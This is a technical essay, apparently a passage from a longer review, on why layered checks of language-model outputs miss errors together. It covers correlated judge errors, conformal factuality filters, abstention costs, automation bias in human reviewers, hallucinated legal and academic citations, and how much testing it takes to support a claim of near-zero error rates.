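All these results assume that every checker is sound, meaning that it may fail to answer but is right whenever it does. This is realistic for the Lean kernel, as long as the question is whether the formal proof is valid. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik mention Hilbert, a system that combines four roles with Lean and solves 99.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems. The assumption is much less realistic for language models that check single steps, since the models tested by Wang and colleagues missed most of the first errors in medical reasoning.

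The theory explicitly excludes checkers that are confidently wrong, and a single one can mislead the system in the example. Suppose step checker 2 gives no verdict and step checker 3 wrongly reports that step 3 is valid. Group check A correctly detects an error, but because steps 1 and 3 appear valid, the system identifies step 2 as the wrong step, although it is valid. If group check B finishes this time, it also correctly detects an error, and because steps 3 and 4 appear valid, its result seems to confirm that step 2 is wrong.

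## Whether the misses of several layers multiply

The usual argument for layering assumes that a second checker catches most of the errors the first one missed. If one checker misses 5% of errors and a second, independent checker also misses 5%, then 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of errors get past both. Răduță and colleagues rely on this argument for HALO, their six-layer system, and describe its escape rate as "the product of the layers' individual misses".

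### Multiplying misses and adding false alarms

If a share *e* of all outputs is wrong, and independent layers miss shares *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on of the errors, then

escape rate = *e* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × …

The table applies this to independent layers that each miss 5% of errors and flag 5% of correct outputs. The system withholds an output if any layer flags it.

| Layers | Errors that every layer misses | Right outputs withheld |
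|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 1 in 64 million | 26.5% |

If false alarms are ignored, the miss rates of several layers can multiply to a low product even when no layer checks anything. A layer that flags half of all outputs at random misses half of the errors, and its misses are independent of every other layer's. Ten such layers let through about one error in a thousand, but also only about one correct answer in a thousand.

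The larger problem is independence. For two checkers that each miss a share *m* of the errors, and whose misses have a correlation of ρ,

P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means both checkers miss the same errors. With *m* at 5% and ρ at 0.5, both checkers miss 2.6% of the errors, ten times as many as independent checkers would. The second checker misses only 5% of all errors, but it misses 52.5% of those that got past the first. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the right combined rate only if engineers measure each layer's rate on the errors that reach it.

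Singh and Pawar's experiment with a chain of four agents can be used to test the rule. In the first agent's text, GPT-4o missed 28.0% of the planted wrong numbers and a number-matching program missed 8.1%. The product is 2.3%, which equals the share that both missed. In the last agent's text, GPT-4o missed 49.1% and the program missed 32.9%. The product is 16.2%, but both missed 23.7%. Numbers that had dropped out of the text by then may explain the difference.

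### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Chen and Avižienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program without communicating and the system takes a majority vote of their results. If the programs fail independently, the chance that most of them fail on the same input shrinks rapidly as the number of programs grows.

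Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, recount that 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have. A later study by Knight and Leveson's team traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures to programmers interpreting ambiguous specifications the same way, using common design strategies and reasoning similarly.

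Eckhardt and Lee explained in theory why separate teams are not enough. All the teams work from the same specification, and some inputs are hard for everyone. The same reasoning applies to checkers. Suppose 90% of errors are easy and every checker catches them, but each checker has a 50% chance of missing any of the hard 10%. Each checker misses 5% of errors overall. Even if two checkers judge each hard error independently, both miss a quarter of the hard errors, or 2.5% of all errors. A third checker of the same kind lowers this to 1.25%, a hundred times the 0.0125% expected from the product rule.

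In general, if θ is the chance that a checker misses a particular error,

P(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all errors are equally hard to catch. Otherwise two checkers of the same kind share more misses than the product rule predicts, even if they never influence each other.

Checkers of different kinds can have a combined miss rate below the product of their individual miss rates. Suppose one checker misses half of one tenth of the errors, another misses half of a different tenth, and each catches all the rest. Each misses 5% of the errors, so the product is 0.25%, but no error escapes both. In a related argument about programs, Littlewood and Miller suggested that teams using different development methods may produce a more dependable system.

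Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed an acceptance test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

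The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is huge, while the smallest one is only as wide as the distance between the outer two points. Some other joint failures came from an ambiguous instruction about angles.

Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on only about 0.3. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual program failures.

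### Language models that share mistakes

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

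Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and because an error in the answer key can mark several good models wrong on the same question. But shared mistakes matter for checking whatever their cause. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used a model to grade others, it accepted answers that repeated its own mistakes and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

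A majority vote across models can also miss answers that some of the models get right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

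Open questions allow many more wrong answers, so models may give the same one less often, as the results of Tan and colleagues suggest. But a checker usually either passes or flags an answer, so two checkers that misjudge the same wrong answer both pass it, even if their reasons differ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for *model judges*, which are language models used as checkers. Nine judges from seven model families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A faithfulness checker answers much the same question about a claim and its source. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

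Each judge was wrong on about a third of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on about one pair in 25,000. The nine judges all gave the same verdict on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

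*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. People disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" were probably defensible. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones. Rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation on the full set, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

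*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges. They had to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench. The *open-weight* models in the test, which anyone can download, were small.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
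| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The formula for two checkers implies that when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time.

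The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The same formula, adapted for unequal error rates, suggests that a typical open-weight judge would be wrong on roughly 45% of a leading judge's errors. It would catch more of them than a second leading judge would, but it would also wrongly contradict the leading judge on about a third of the pairs that judge got right. The mixed panel shows this trade-off. It had the most independent information, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies.

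Some judges can also fail together even when the average correlation is low. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 RewardBench pairs on which the majority of a larger open-weight panel was wrong. In 104 of them, removing one group of judges with similar errors made the majority right.

### HALO's six layers

Răduță and colleagues recognise that a model judge shares blind spots with the generator. They therefore ask for layers "whose failure modes do not coincide", and HALO combines six:

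- *Grounded generation* retrieves passages from approved documents and has the model answer from them.
- *Constrained execution* takes the model through a fixed set of states and limits its use of tools.
- *Verification* uses a model judge along with programs that search the source for each value and check sums and dates.
- *Abstention* withholds an answer if its score is too low or if the search found nothing relevant.
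- *Traceability* records every search, tool call and model call.
- *Oversight* tracks quality over time and tests repairs when it falls.

Most of the reduction from multiplying miss rates has to come from the separate signals within verification, because the six layers don't each add a miss rate. Grounded generation and constrained execution make errors rarer, which lowers *e* in the formula. Abstention relies mostly on the verification scores, so it cannot stop an error that verification rated as safe. Traceability and oversight help engineers after an answer has gone out.

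Those signals also share a source. If the search retrieves an outdated price list, the generator may copy a wrong price from it, and both signals will indicate that the price is correct. Răduță and colleagues mention that the generator and the judge can agree on a falsehood in this way, but the text search has the same weakness.

Răduță and colleagues' main illustration is an invented insurer called Meridian. Its system for reading claims has a hallucination rate of 28%, which a repair lowers to 8% on 50 test cases. These figures are invented to explain the mechanism, so they are not evidence that it works. Even in this example, correctness rises only to 88%, short of the insurer's target of 90%.

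### The test on 2,700 responses

Răduță and colleagues also tested a simplified version of two verification signals on RAGTruth, a collection of real responses by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models had answered questions, summarised texts and described structured records. People had marked every passage that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. About 35% of the 2,700 test responses contained at least one such passage.

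The first signal was text matching, which looks for exact or similar wording in the source and checks simple arithmetic. Its AUROC was 0.640. At the chosen threshold, it had a recall of 84.2% and a precision of 41.5%, which gives approximately these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 942 responses with a hallucination | 793 | 149 |
| 1,758 responses without one | 1,118 | 640 |

The recall is high partly because matching flags 71% of all responses. Flagging the same number at random would, on average, catch 71% of the faulty ones. If the system withheld everything flagged, users would receive 29% of the responses, and 19% of those would still contain a hallucination.

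Răduță and colleagues say that matching works best on descriptions of structured records, where its F1 score was 0.776. The published rates for the three kinds of task imply that about 64% of these descriptions contained a hallucination, so flagging every one would have given a slightly higher F1 score, about 0.78. The AUROC of 0.667 shows that matching distinguishes faulty descriptions from sound ones somewhat better than chance. On questions and summaries, the AUROC was only about 0.57.

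The second signal, a model judge, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging the judge's score with the matching score lowered these slightly, to 0.841 and 0.837. Average precision, another measure of ranking, rose by about 0.01 in both cases. Combining the signals therefore gave far less improvement than multiplying their misses would suggest.

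Răduță and colleagues point out that averaging is a poor way to combine a strong signal with a weak one. They suggest learning the weights from data, or withholding a response if either signal flags it. The second option would catch more errors, but matching alone withholds 71% of responses at this threshold, so coverage could not exceed 29%.

The test does not show how many of the 149 faulty responses that matching missed would have been caught by the judge, and the product rule can't be applied without that number. If the judge missed 20% of errors, independently of matching, about 30 of the 149 would escape both checks. If its misses overlapped with those of matching as much as possible, all 149 would escape. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two of the six layers, so the escape rate of the whole system is unknown.

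### Two medical systems

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system from the University of Bamberg that helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. HAIMEDA uses different checks for different kinds of claim. Before the model writes, a logic program checks that the required information is present. Afterwards, other programs compare the draft with the source material. They accept a date in a different format but flag the device number BF-1HTJO if the source has BF-1HTJ0, with a zero at the end. For whole statements, the system measures how similar the draft and the source are in meaning and wording.

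Sigloch and Benzmüller planted errors and removed information to test each component 100 times:

| Part of the report | False content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

The miss rates for false content, 17%, 24% and 28%, each apply to a different kind of error, so they can't be multiplied to get an overall miss rate of about 1%. If the check on identifiers misses a false device number, the check on statements may not examine that number. If the three kinds of error were equally common and each had one check, the overall miss rate would be the average, 23%.

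Comparing two identifiers is exact, but a program must first recognise them in the text. That may explain why detection reached only 83%. Sigloch and Benzmüller say their results depend on how well the rules cover the domain. They worked with one expert, and they did not remove components one at a time to measure what each contributed. Writing a report took 30% less time overall, although the expert's final review took twice as long.

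Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, report a much stronger result. CHECK, a system for clinical questions, reduced the hallucination rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 31% to 0.3% in their report. It has two layers. In one, a model judges an answer against a database of clinical trials. In the other, a classifier uses the probabilities that several models assign to the words of the answer. The system accepts the answer if both layers pass it, and an expert decides if they disagree.

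The fall from 31% to 0.3% did not come from these layers. The researchers asked 15 questions about each of 100 trials and varied the information that the model received. The judge then labelled the answers:

| Information given to the model | Supported | Contradicted | Neither | Inconsistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full record of the trial | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
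| Prepared summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The rate of contradicted answers was 31% when the model had only a title, 3.6% when it had the full record but no prepared summary, and 0.3% when it had a summary containing the relevant facts. The drop measures the benefit of better information, since no checker caught or corrected the errors that disappeared.

The 0.3% is also hard to interpret because Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries from the official records, answered the questions, and judged the answers against the summaries. If a summary gave the wrong dose of a drug, the model could copy the dose into its answer and then judge that answer correct. People reviewed samples of the summaries and of the judge's verdicts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

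The classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 on the trial questions. But it was trained on the judge's labels, so it may have learned some of the judge's mistakes too. The training examples also mixed answers based on summaries, which were mostly right, with answers based on titles, which were often wrong, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell these two kinds of answer apart. To test it on answers that the database could not settle, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had people review the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring answers. The classifier was right on 19 of the 20, but answers with extreme scores are usually the easiest to classify. The researchers do not report how often both layers pass the same false answer, which determines the escape rate.

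### Giving each layer a different question

One way to address shared blind spots is to have each layer check something different. A program can look up whether a cited paper exists, a text search can check whether a quotation appears in it, and a model judge can assess whether the quotation supports the claim. This also avoids using language models for checks that a program can do exactly.

Kohli found almost the same correlation with each wording, so rewording the question for another language model is not enough to make the misses independent. Singh and Pawar's result on the first agent's text is more encouraging. The combined miss rate was almost exactly the product of the separate rates, and only the program had reference values. Giving the checks different evidence may therefore matter more than changing the wording or supplier, although one experiment with planted numbers cannot establish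 this.

When layers check for different things, each error may also be covered by only one of them. In the citation example, the register and the search can both pass a real quotation that doesn't support the claim, so only the judge can catch it. Adding a check on the journal's name would not reduce this risk. For misses to multiply, at least two layers must be able to catch the same error, and they must tend to miss it for different reasons.

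Suppose the scanning software misreads an invoice total of 1,234.56 as 1,284.56, and the model copies the wrong figure. A text search finds 1,284.56 in the scanned text, and a model judge that reads the same text agrees that the total is supported. Both layers miss the error because they rely on the same misreading. The sum check catches it because the two items on the invoice still add up to 1,234.56.

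## Withholding answers and handing them to people

A system could avoid every error by declining every request, so a goal of zero errors also needs a minimum share of requests that the system must answer. Designers then have to decide which requests it should not answer, and whether to refuse them or hand them to a person.

### Error against coverage

Systems that abstain usually score each answer and withhold those that score below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. It also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, provided that wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. If the scores were random, a higher cutoff would leave that error rate about the same.

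Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured this trade-off for systems that search Wikipedia before they answer. In one test, GPT-6 Luna answered 60 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several articles. A filter then removed claims with low scores, and the user got no answer if none remained. The table gives the results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. The last column compares each setting with the one above it.

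| Filter setting | Every claim supported | Some claim unsupported | No answer | Extra refusals per faulty answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 81.4 | 18.6 | 0 | – |
| 80% | 80.8 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 76.3 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 70.7 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 2.8 |
| 92.5% | 61.6 | 5.7 | 32.7 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 34.7 | 1.7 | 63.5 | 7.7 |

Avoiding errors becomes more expensive as the filter gets stricter. The last step avoids only 4 faulty answers and leaves 31 more questions unanswered.

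The best setting depends on what errors and refusals cost. Suppose a faulty answer costs a company €100 and a refusal costs €20. The company should then tighten the filter as long as each error avoided adds fewer than five refusals. By this rule it should choose the 92.5% setting, which costs about €1,230 per 100 questions. The strictest setting costs about €1,440, no filter costs €1,860, and refusing everything costs €2,000.

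The company could also pass the unanswered questions to an employee. If each question takes €5 of working time and the employee gets 10% wrong, the average cost is €15 per question, which is less than a refusal costs. If the employee got more than 15% wrong, refusing would be cheaper.

If a refusal were penalised as much as an error, as in the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, using no filter would give the lowest total penalty of the options in the table.

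### Choosing the cutoff with a guarantee

The percentages that name the filter settings are targets for a statistical method called *conformal factuality*. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced it to control how often an answer contains a false claim. It works as follows:

- A language model splits each answer into single claims.
- The system scores every claim. In the version that worked best, the model writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of those answers that contain the claim.
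- People label the claims in a set of *calibration* answers as right or wrong.
- For each calibration answer, the developer records the highest score of any wrong claim. A cutoff just above this score would remove every wrong claim from that answer.
- The developer sorts these recorded scores and sets the cutoff just above one of them. With *n* calibration answers and a permitted error rate of α, it is the one in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.
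- When a user asks a new question, the system drops all claims that score below the cutoff and joins the rest into a text.

With nine calibration answers and a permitted error rate of 20%, the cutoff comes from the eighth-lowest recorded score. The new answer's highest-scoring wrong claim is unknown, but if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine calibration scores. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score, so the filter has at least an 80% chance of removing every wrong claim.

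The formula also limits how strict the target can be. Nine calibration answers cannot support a target above 90%, because the formula would require the tenth answer in the order and there are only nine. With a stricter target, the system would have to drop every claim. A 99% target needs at least 99 labelled answers, a 99.9% target needs at least 999, and no number is enough for 100%.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. From a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and three supposed nominations for a literary award, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*. In a test of 50 biographies, it raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. GPT-4 was already right more often on mathematics problems, where removing about a tenth of the claims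 raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over questions, so a system can meet a 90% target even though half of its biographies of obscure people contain an error. This would happen if four fifths of the questions were about famous people and the filter left no errors in those answers.

An empty answer also counts as correct, because it contains no false claim. Rehman and Yeh report results for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. With a target of 95%, GPT-6 Luna answered only 17% of the questions, and 89% of those answers were fully supported. Counting the empty answers as correct raises the score to 98%, above the target, even though about one in nine of the non-empty answers contains an unsupported claim.

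At the 95% target, between 17% and 60% of questions still got an answer across two models and three question sets. Each set had only 60 questions. A model from the same family judged whether each model's claims were supported, so the true support rates may be lower.

Even less content survived in a test reported in *Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026). The system merges answers from several language models, scores each claim by how strongly the models' separate answers support it, and removes claims with low scores. On 125 biographies, the average share of fully supported answers exceeded each of the six targets. But the filter kept only 1.7% to 9.8% of the supported claims, and 30% to 75% of the answers were empty. On medical questions, it kept 37.3% of the supported claims with a 90% target.

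Much of this loss comes from the scores. If several models repeat the same misconception, it gets a high score, and the cutoff has to rise above it. A true fact that only one model mentions gets a low score and is removed. In a separate test on biographies, Rahali and colleagues found that agreement between models had an AUROC of only 0.687. Calibration only chooses a cutoff for the scores it receives, so it cannot correct a poor ranking. Rehman and Yeh's score has a similar weakness. It measures how closely a claim resembles a retrieved passage, and a claim with the wrong year can resemble the passage almost as closely as one with the right year.

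### When conditions change after calibration

The proof assumes that new questions and answers resemble the calibration data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, deliberately broke this assumption by calibrating the filter on claims by GPT-4 and applying it to answers by a smaller model. The share of answers without a false claim could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Some scoring methods were more reliable with one model, but they removed many more true claims and were less reliable with other models.

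In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell short of the target. Adding a similar share of false claims to the calibration data brought the results back to the target but left many more answers empty. A developer would also have to know in advance how many false claims to expect.

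The guarantee can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested a related method that answers multiple-choice questions with a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. They varied the numerical precision at which the model ran and its *temperature*, which controls how evenly it spreads probability over the options. In one comparison across eight small models, the set included the right option 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst combination fell to 50.8%. In other comparisons, a mismatch did little harm or made the sets larger than necessary.

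A company that lowers numerical precision to save memory could therefore invalidate its guarantee without noticing, because the filter would keep running as before. The company would have to label new answers to detect the change.

### People as a checking layer

Many systems send doubtful answers to a person, whose judgement counts as the final check. But reviewers also miss errors, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

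*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a controlled study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right rating after a correct suggestion | Right rating after a wrong suggestion |
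|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures don't include how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include this comparison. Wrong AI advice significantly reduced their accuracy compared with having no advice.

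Miss rates this high can make a review cost more than it saves. In the company example, releasing an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong costs €10 on average. A €5 review that catches nine errors in ten reduces the average cost of errors to €1, for a total of €6. If the reviewer catches only 45.5% of errors, they still cost €5.45 on average, and the total is €10.45. Skipping the review would then be slightly cheaper, even if the reviewer never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

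Reviewers can also reject or overlook good output. In one randomised study, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites both this study and a later trial that found a modest improvement.

A general warning does not solve the problem. In one experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), warning people in advance that AI was an unreliable source of information lowered their trust in it, but false AI content influenced their reasoning as much as before. People do respond to errors they notice, but a reviewer who overlooks an error has no such reason to rely on the AI less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026),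 577 participants made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who observed more errors used it less.

The radiologists were rating images. The review in *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent text could plausibly make automation bias worse, but that this is untested. Evidence about text comes from ordinary work, where many human checks have missed invented citations.

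### Citations that nobody looked up

A single search is usually enough to check whether a court decision or a paper exists, but lawyers and litigants keep filing documents that cite invented cases. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated falsehoods. In most of these decisions, the court found or implied that a party had relied on the false material. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October, according to the legal website Vaquill, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States.

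These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. They also leave out false citations that no court noticed. But in each case where a lawyer filed the document, a trained professional checked the citation poorly or not at all.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers submitted at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and handed in copies of the supposed texts. ChatGPT had written those texts too, so they were not independent evidence that the decisions existed. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

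UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new US court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Filers who use specialised legal research tools still need to make this check. The same article cites a Stanford evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

Large organisations with several stages of review have made the same mistake. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 price of a report for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, and Deloitte confirmed that it had used generative AI. Prem AI's *Beyond Zero Hallucination AI*, an article by a company that sells AI infrastructure, notes that the report had passed through experienced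 consultants and the firm's review process.

The most systematic count concerns research on language models itself. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conference series in 2024 and 2025, including workshops. A program extracted more than 740,000 references and picked out those that mentioned these conferences or a well-known preprint server. It then searched several databases for similar titles, and people checked the references that had no close match. They found 295 papers that cited at least one work that apparently does not exist, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the latest conference, EMNLP 2025, the share of such papers reached 3.7%.

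The true number is probably higher, since the program considered only some references and people checked only those without a match. AI may not have invented all the faulty references, though. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may have copied some from search engines or reference managers.

Each check was easy, but the checks failed partly because there were so many to do. A typical paper had about 39 references, and most of the affected papers had only one or two suspect ones. A reviewer who looked up every reference in every paper from 2025 would have found no suspect ones in about 97% of the papers. Reviewers also had little time and often worked outside their own field, where an unfamiliar title does not look suspicious.

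### Better evidence and selective routing

Defenders of human review can reply that these reviewers had poor support. They had to search for the evidence themselves, and nobody told them where to look. A better system would show the evidence next to each claim and send people only the doubtful cases.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias grows when an output is harder to verify, so a link to the exact passage in a source should help. But it also reports that explanations of an AI system's decision do not reliably reduce the bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. This may be because an explanation gives the reader reasons to accept the answer without providing a way to check it, as a source passage does.

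Evidence also helps only if the reader opens it. Sakai and colleagues found a reference to an invented article on AI for language learning, complete with authors, journal and page numbers. Its title linked to a real paper about something else. The link would have made the reference look better supported to a reviewer who did not follow it.

The conference data can also be used to test selective routing, such as a rule that people check only papers with at least a set number of references that the program could not match.

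| Unmatched references | Papers to check | Papers with an invented reference | Share of the 295 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 20% |
| 3 or more | 168 | 96 | 33% |
| 2 or more | 694 | 172 | 58% |
| 1 or more | 2,950 | 295 | 100% |

Routing makes people's checks far more productive. By checking 168 papers, less than 1% of the total, people would find a third of the known cases of invented references, and more than half of the papers they checked would contain one. To find the rest, they would have to check 2,782 more papers, and only about one in 14 of those would contain an invented reference. Most of the unmatched references were false alarms caused by errors in reading the PDF files or by small differences in titles.

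Sending answers to a person also depends on a score that marks wrong answers as doubtful. In the conference study, the program compared references with outside databases, so invented titles stood out however confidently people had cited them. But a system that sends answers to a person only when the model seems uncertain would release, without review, the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

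## How a claim of zero could be tested

A company that releases most answers without review may go months without learning of an error. To support a claim of zero errors, it has to run the system on a set of questions and check every answer. Even if it finds no errors, the true error rate may be above zero, and how far above it could plausibly be depends on the size of the test.

### What a clean test proves

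If a system gets each answer wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, starts from this formula. By the same formula, a system that gets 1% of answers wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. A test of 300 questions with no errors therefore rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it does not rule out lower ones. In general, after *n* answers without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

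| Answers without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

By this rule, even MAKER's flawless run of 1,048,575 moves is compatible with almost three errors per million moves.

The limit holds only if the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another. For example, an error-free test on invoices from regular suppliers is weak evidence of reliability on invoices from new ones.

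The system must also stay the same during the test. If the developers repair an error that the test reveals, the earlier error-free answers came from a different system, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. If they leave the system unchanged and count one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Repeating the test until the system makes no errors defeats the test's purpose. A system with a 1% error rate has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 tests with 300 new questions each. If the company publishes only the test the system passed, outsiders cannot tell that it failed the others. Testers can prevent this by *preregistering* the study, which means publishing the questions and the plan beforehand.

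### Errors per claim and errors per report

An error rate also needs a unit, such as errors per claim or the share of reports with an error. If 0.1% of claims are wrong and escape every check, about 18% of 200-claim reports will contain at least one error (1 − 0.999^200). A vendor could advertise the 0.1% figure even though a customer who has to sign the report is more interested in the 18%.

The 18% figure depends on errors being independent. If no report contained more than one error, 20% of reports would contain one. If errors occurred only in reports where all 200 claims were wrong, for instance because the system had retrieved the wrong company's accounts, only 0.1% of reports would contain errors.

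Counting claims instead of reports does not reduce the amount of testing needed. To show that at most 1% of reports contain an error, testers need about 300 error-free reports. At 200 claims per report, that is 60,000 correct claims, enough to show that at most 0.005% of claims are wrong. That rate still allows an error in about 1% of reports. If claims in the same report tend to be wrong together, they are not independent trials, and the 0.005% limit is too low.

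### Rates too small to test

Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

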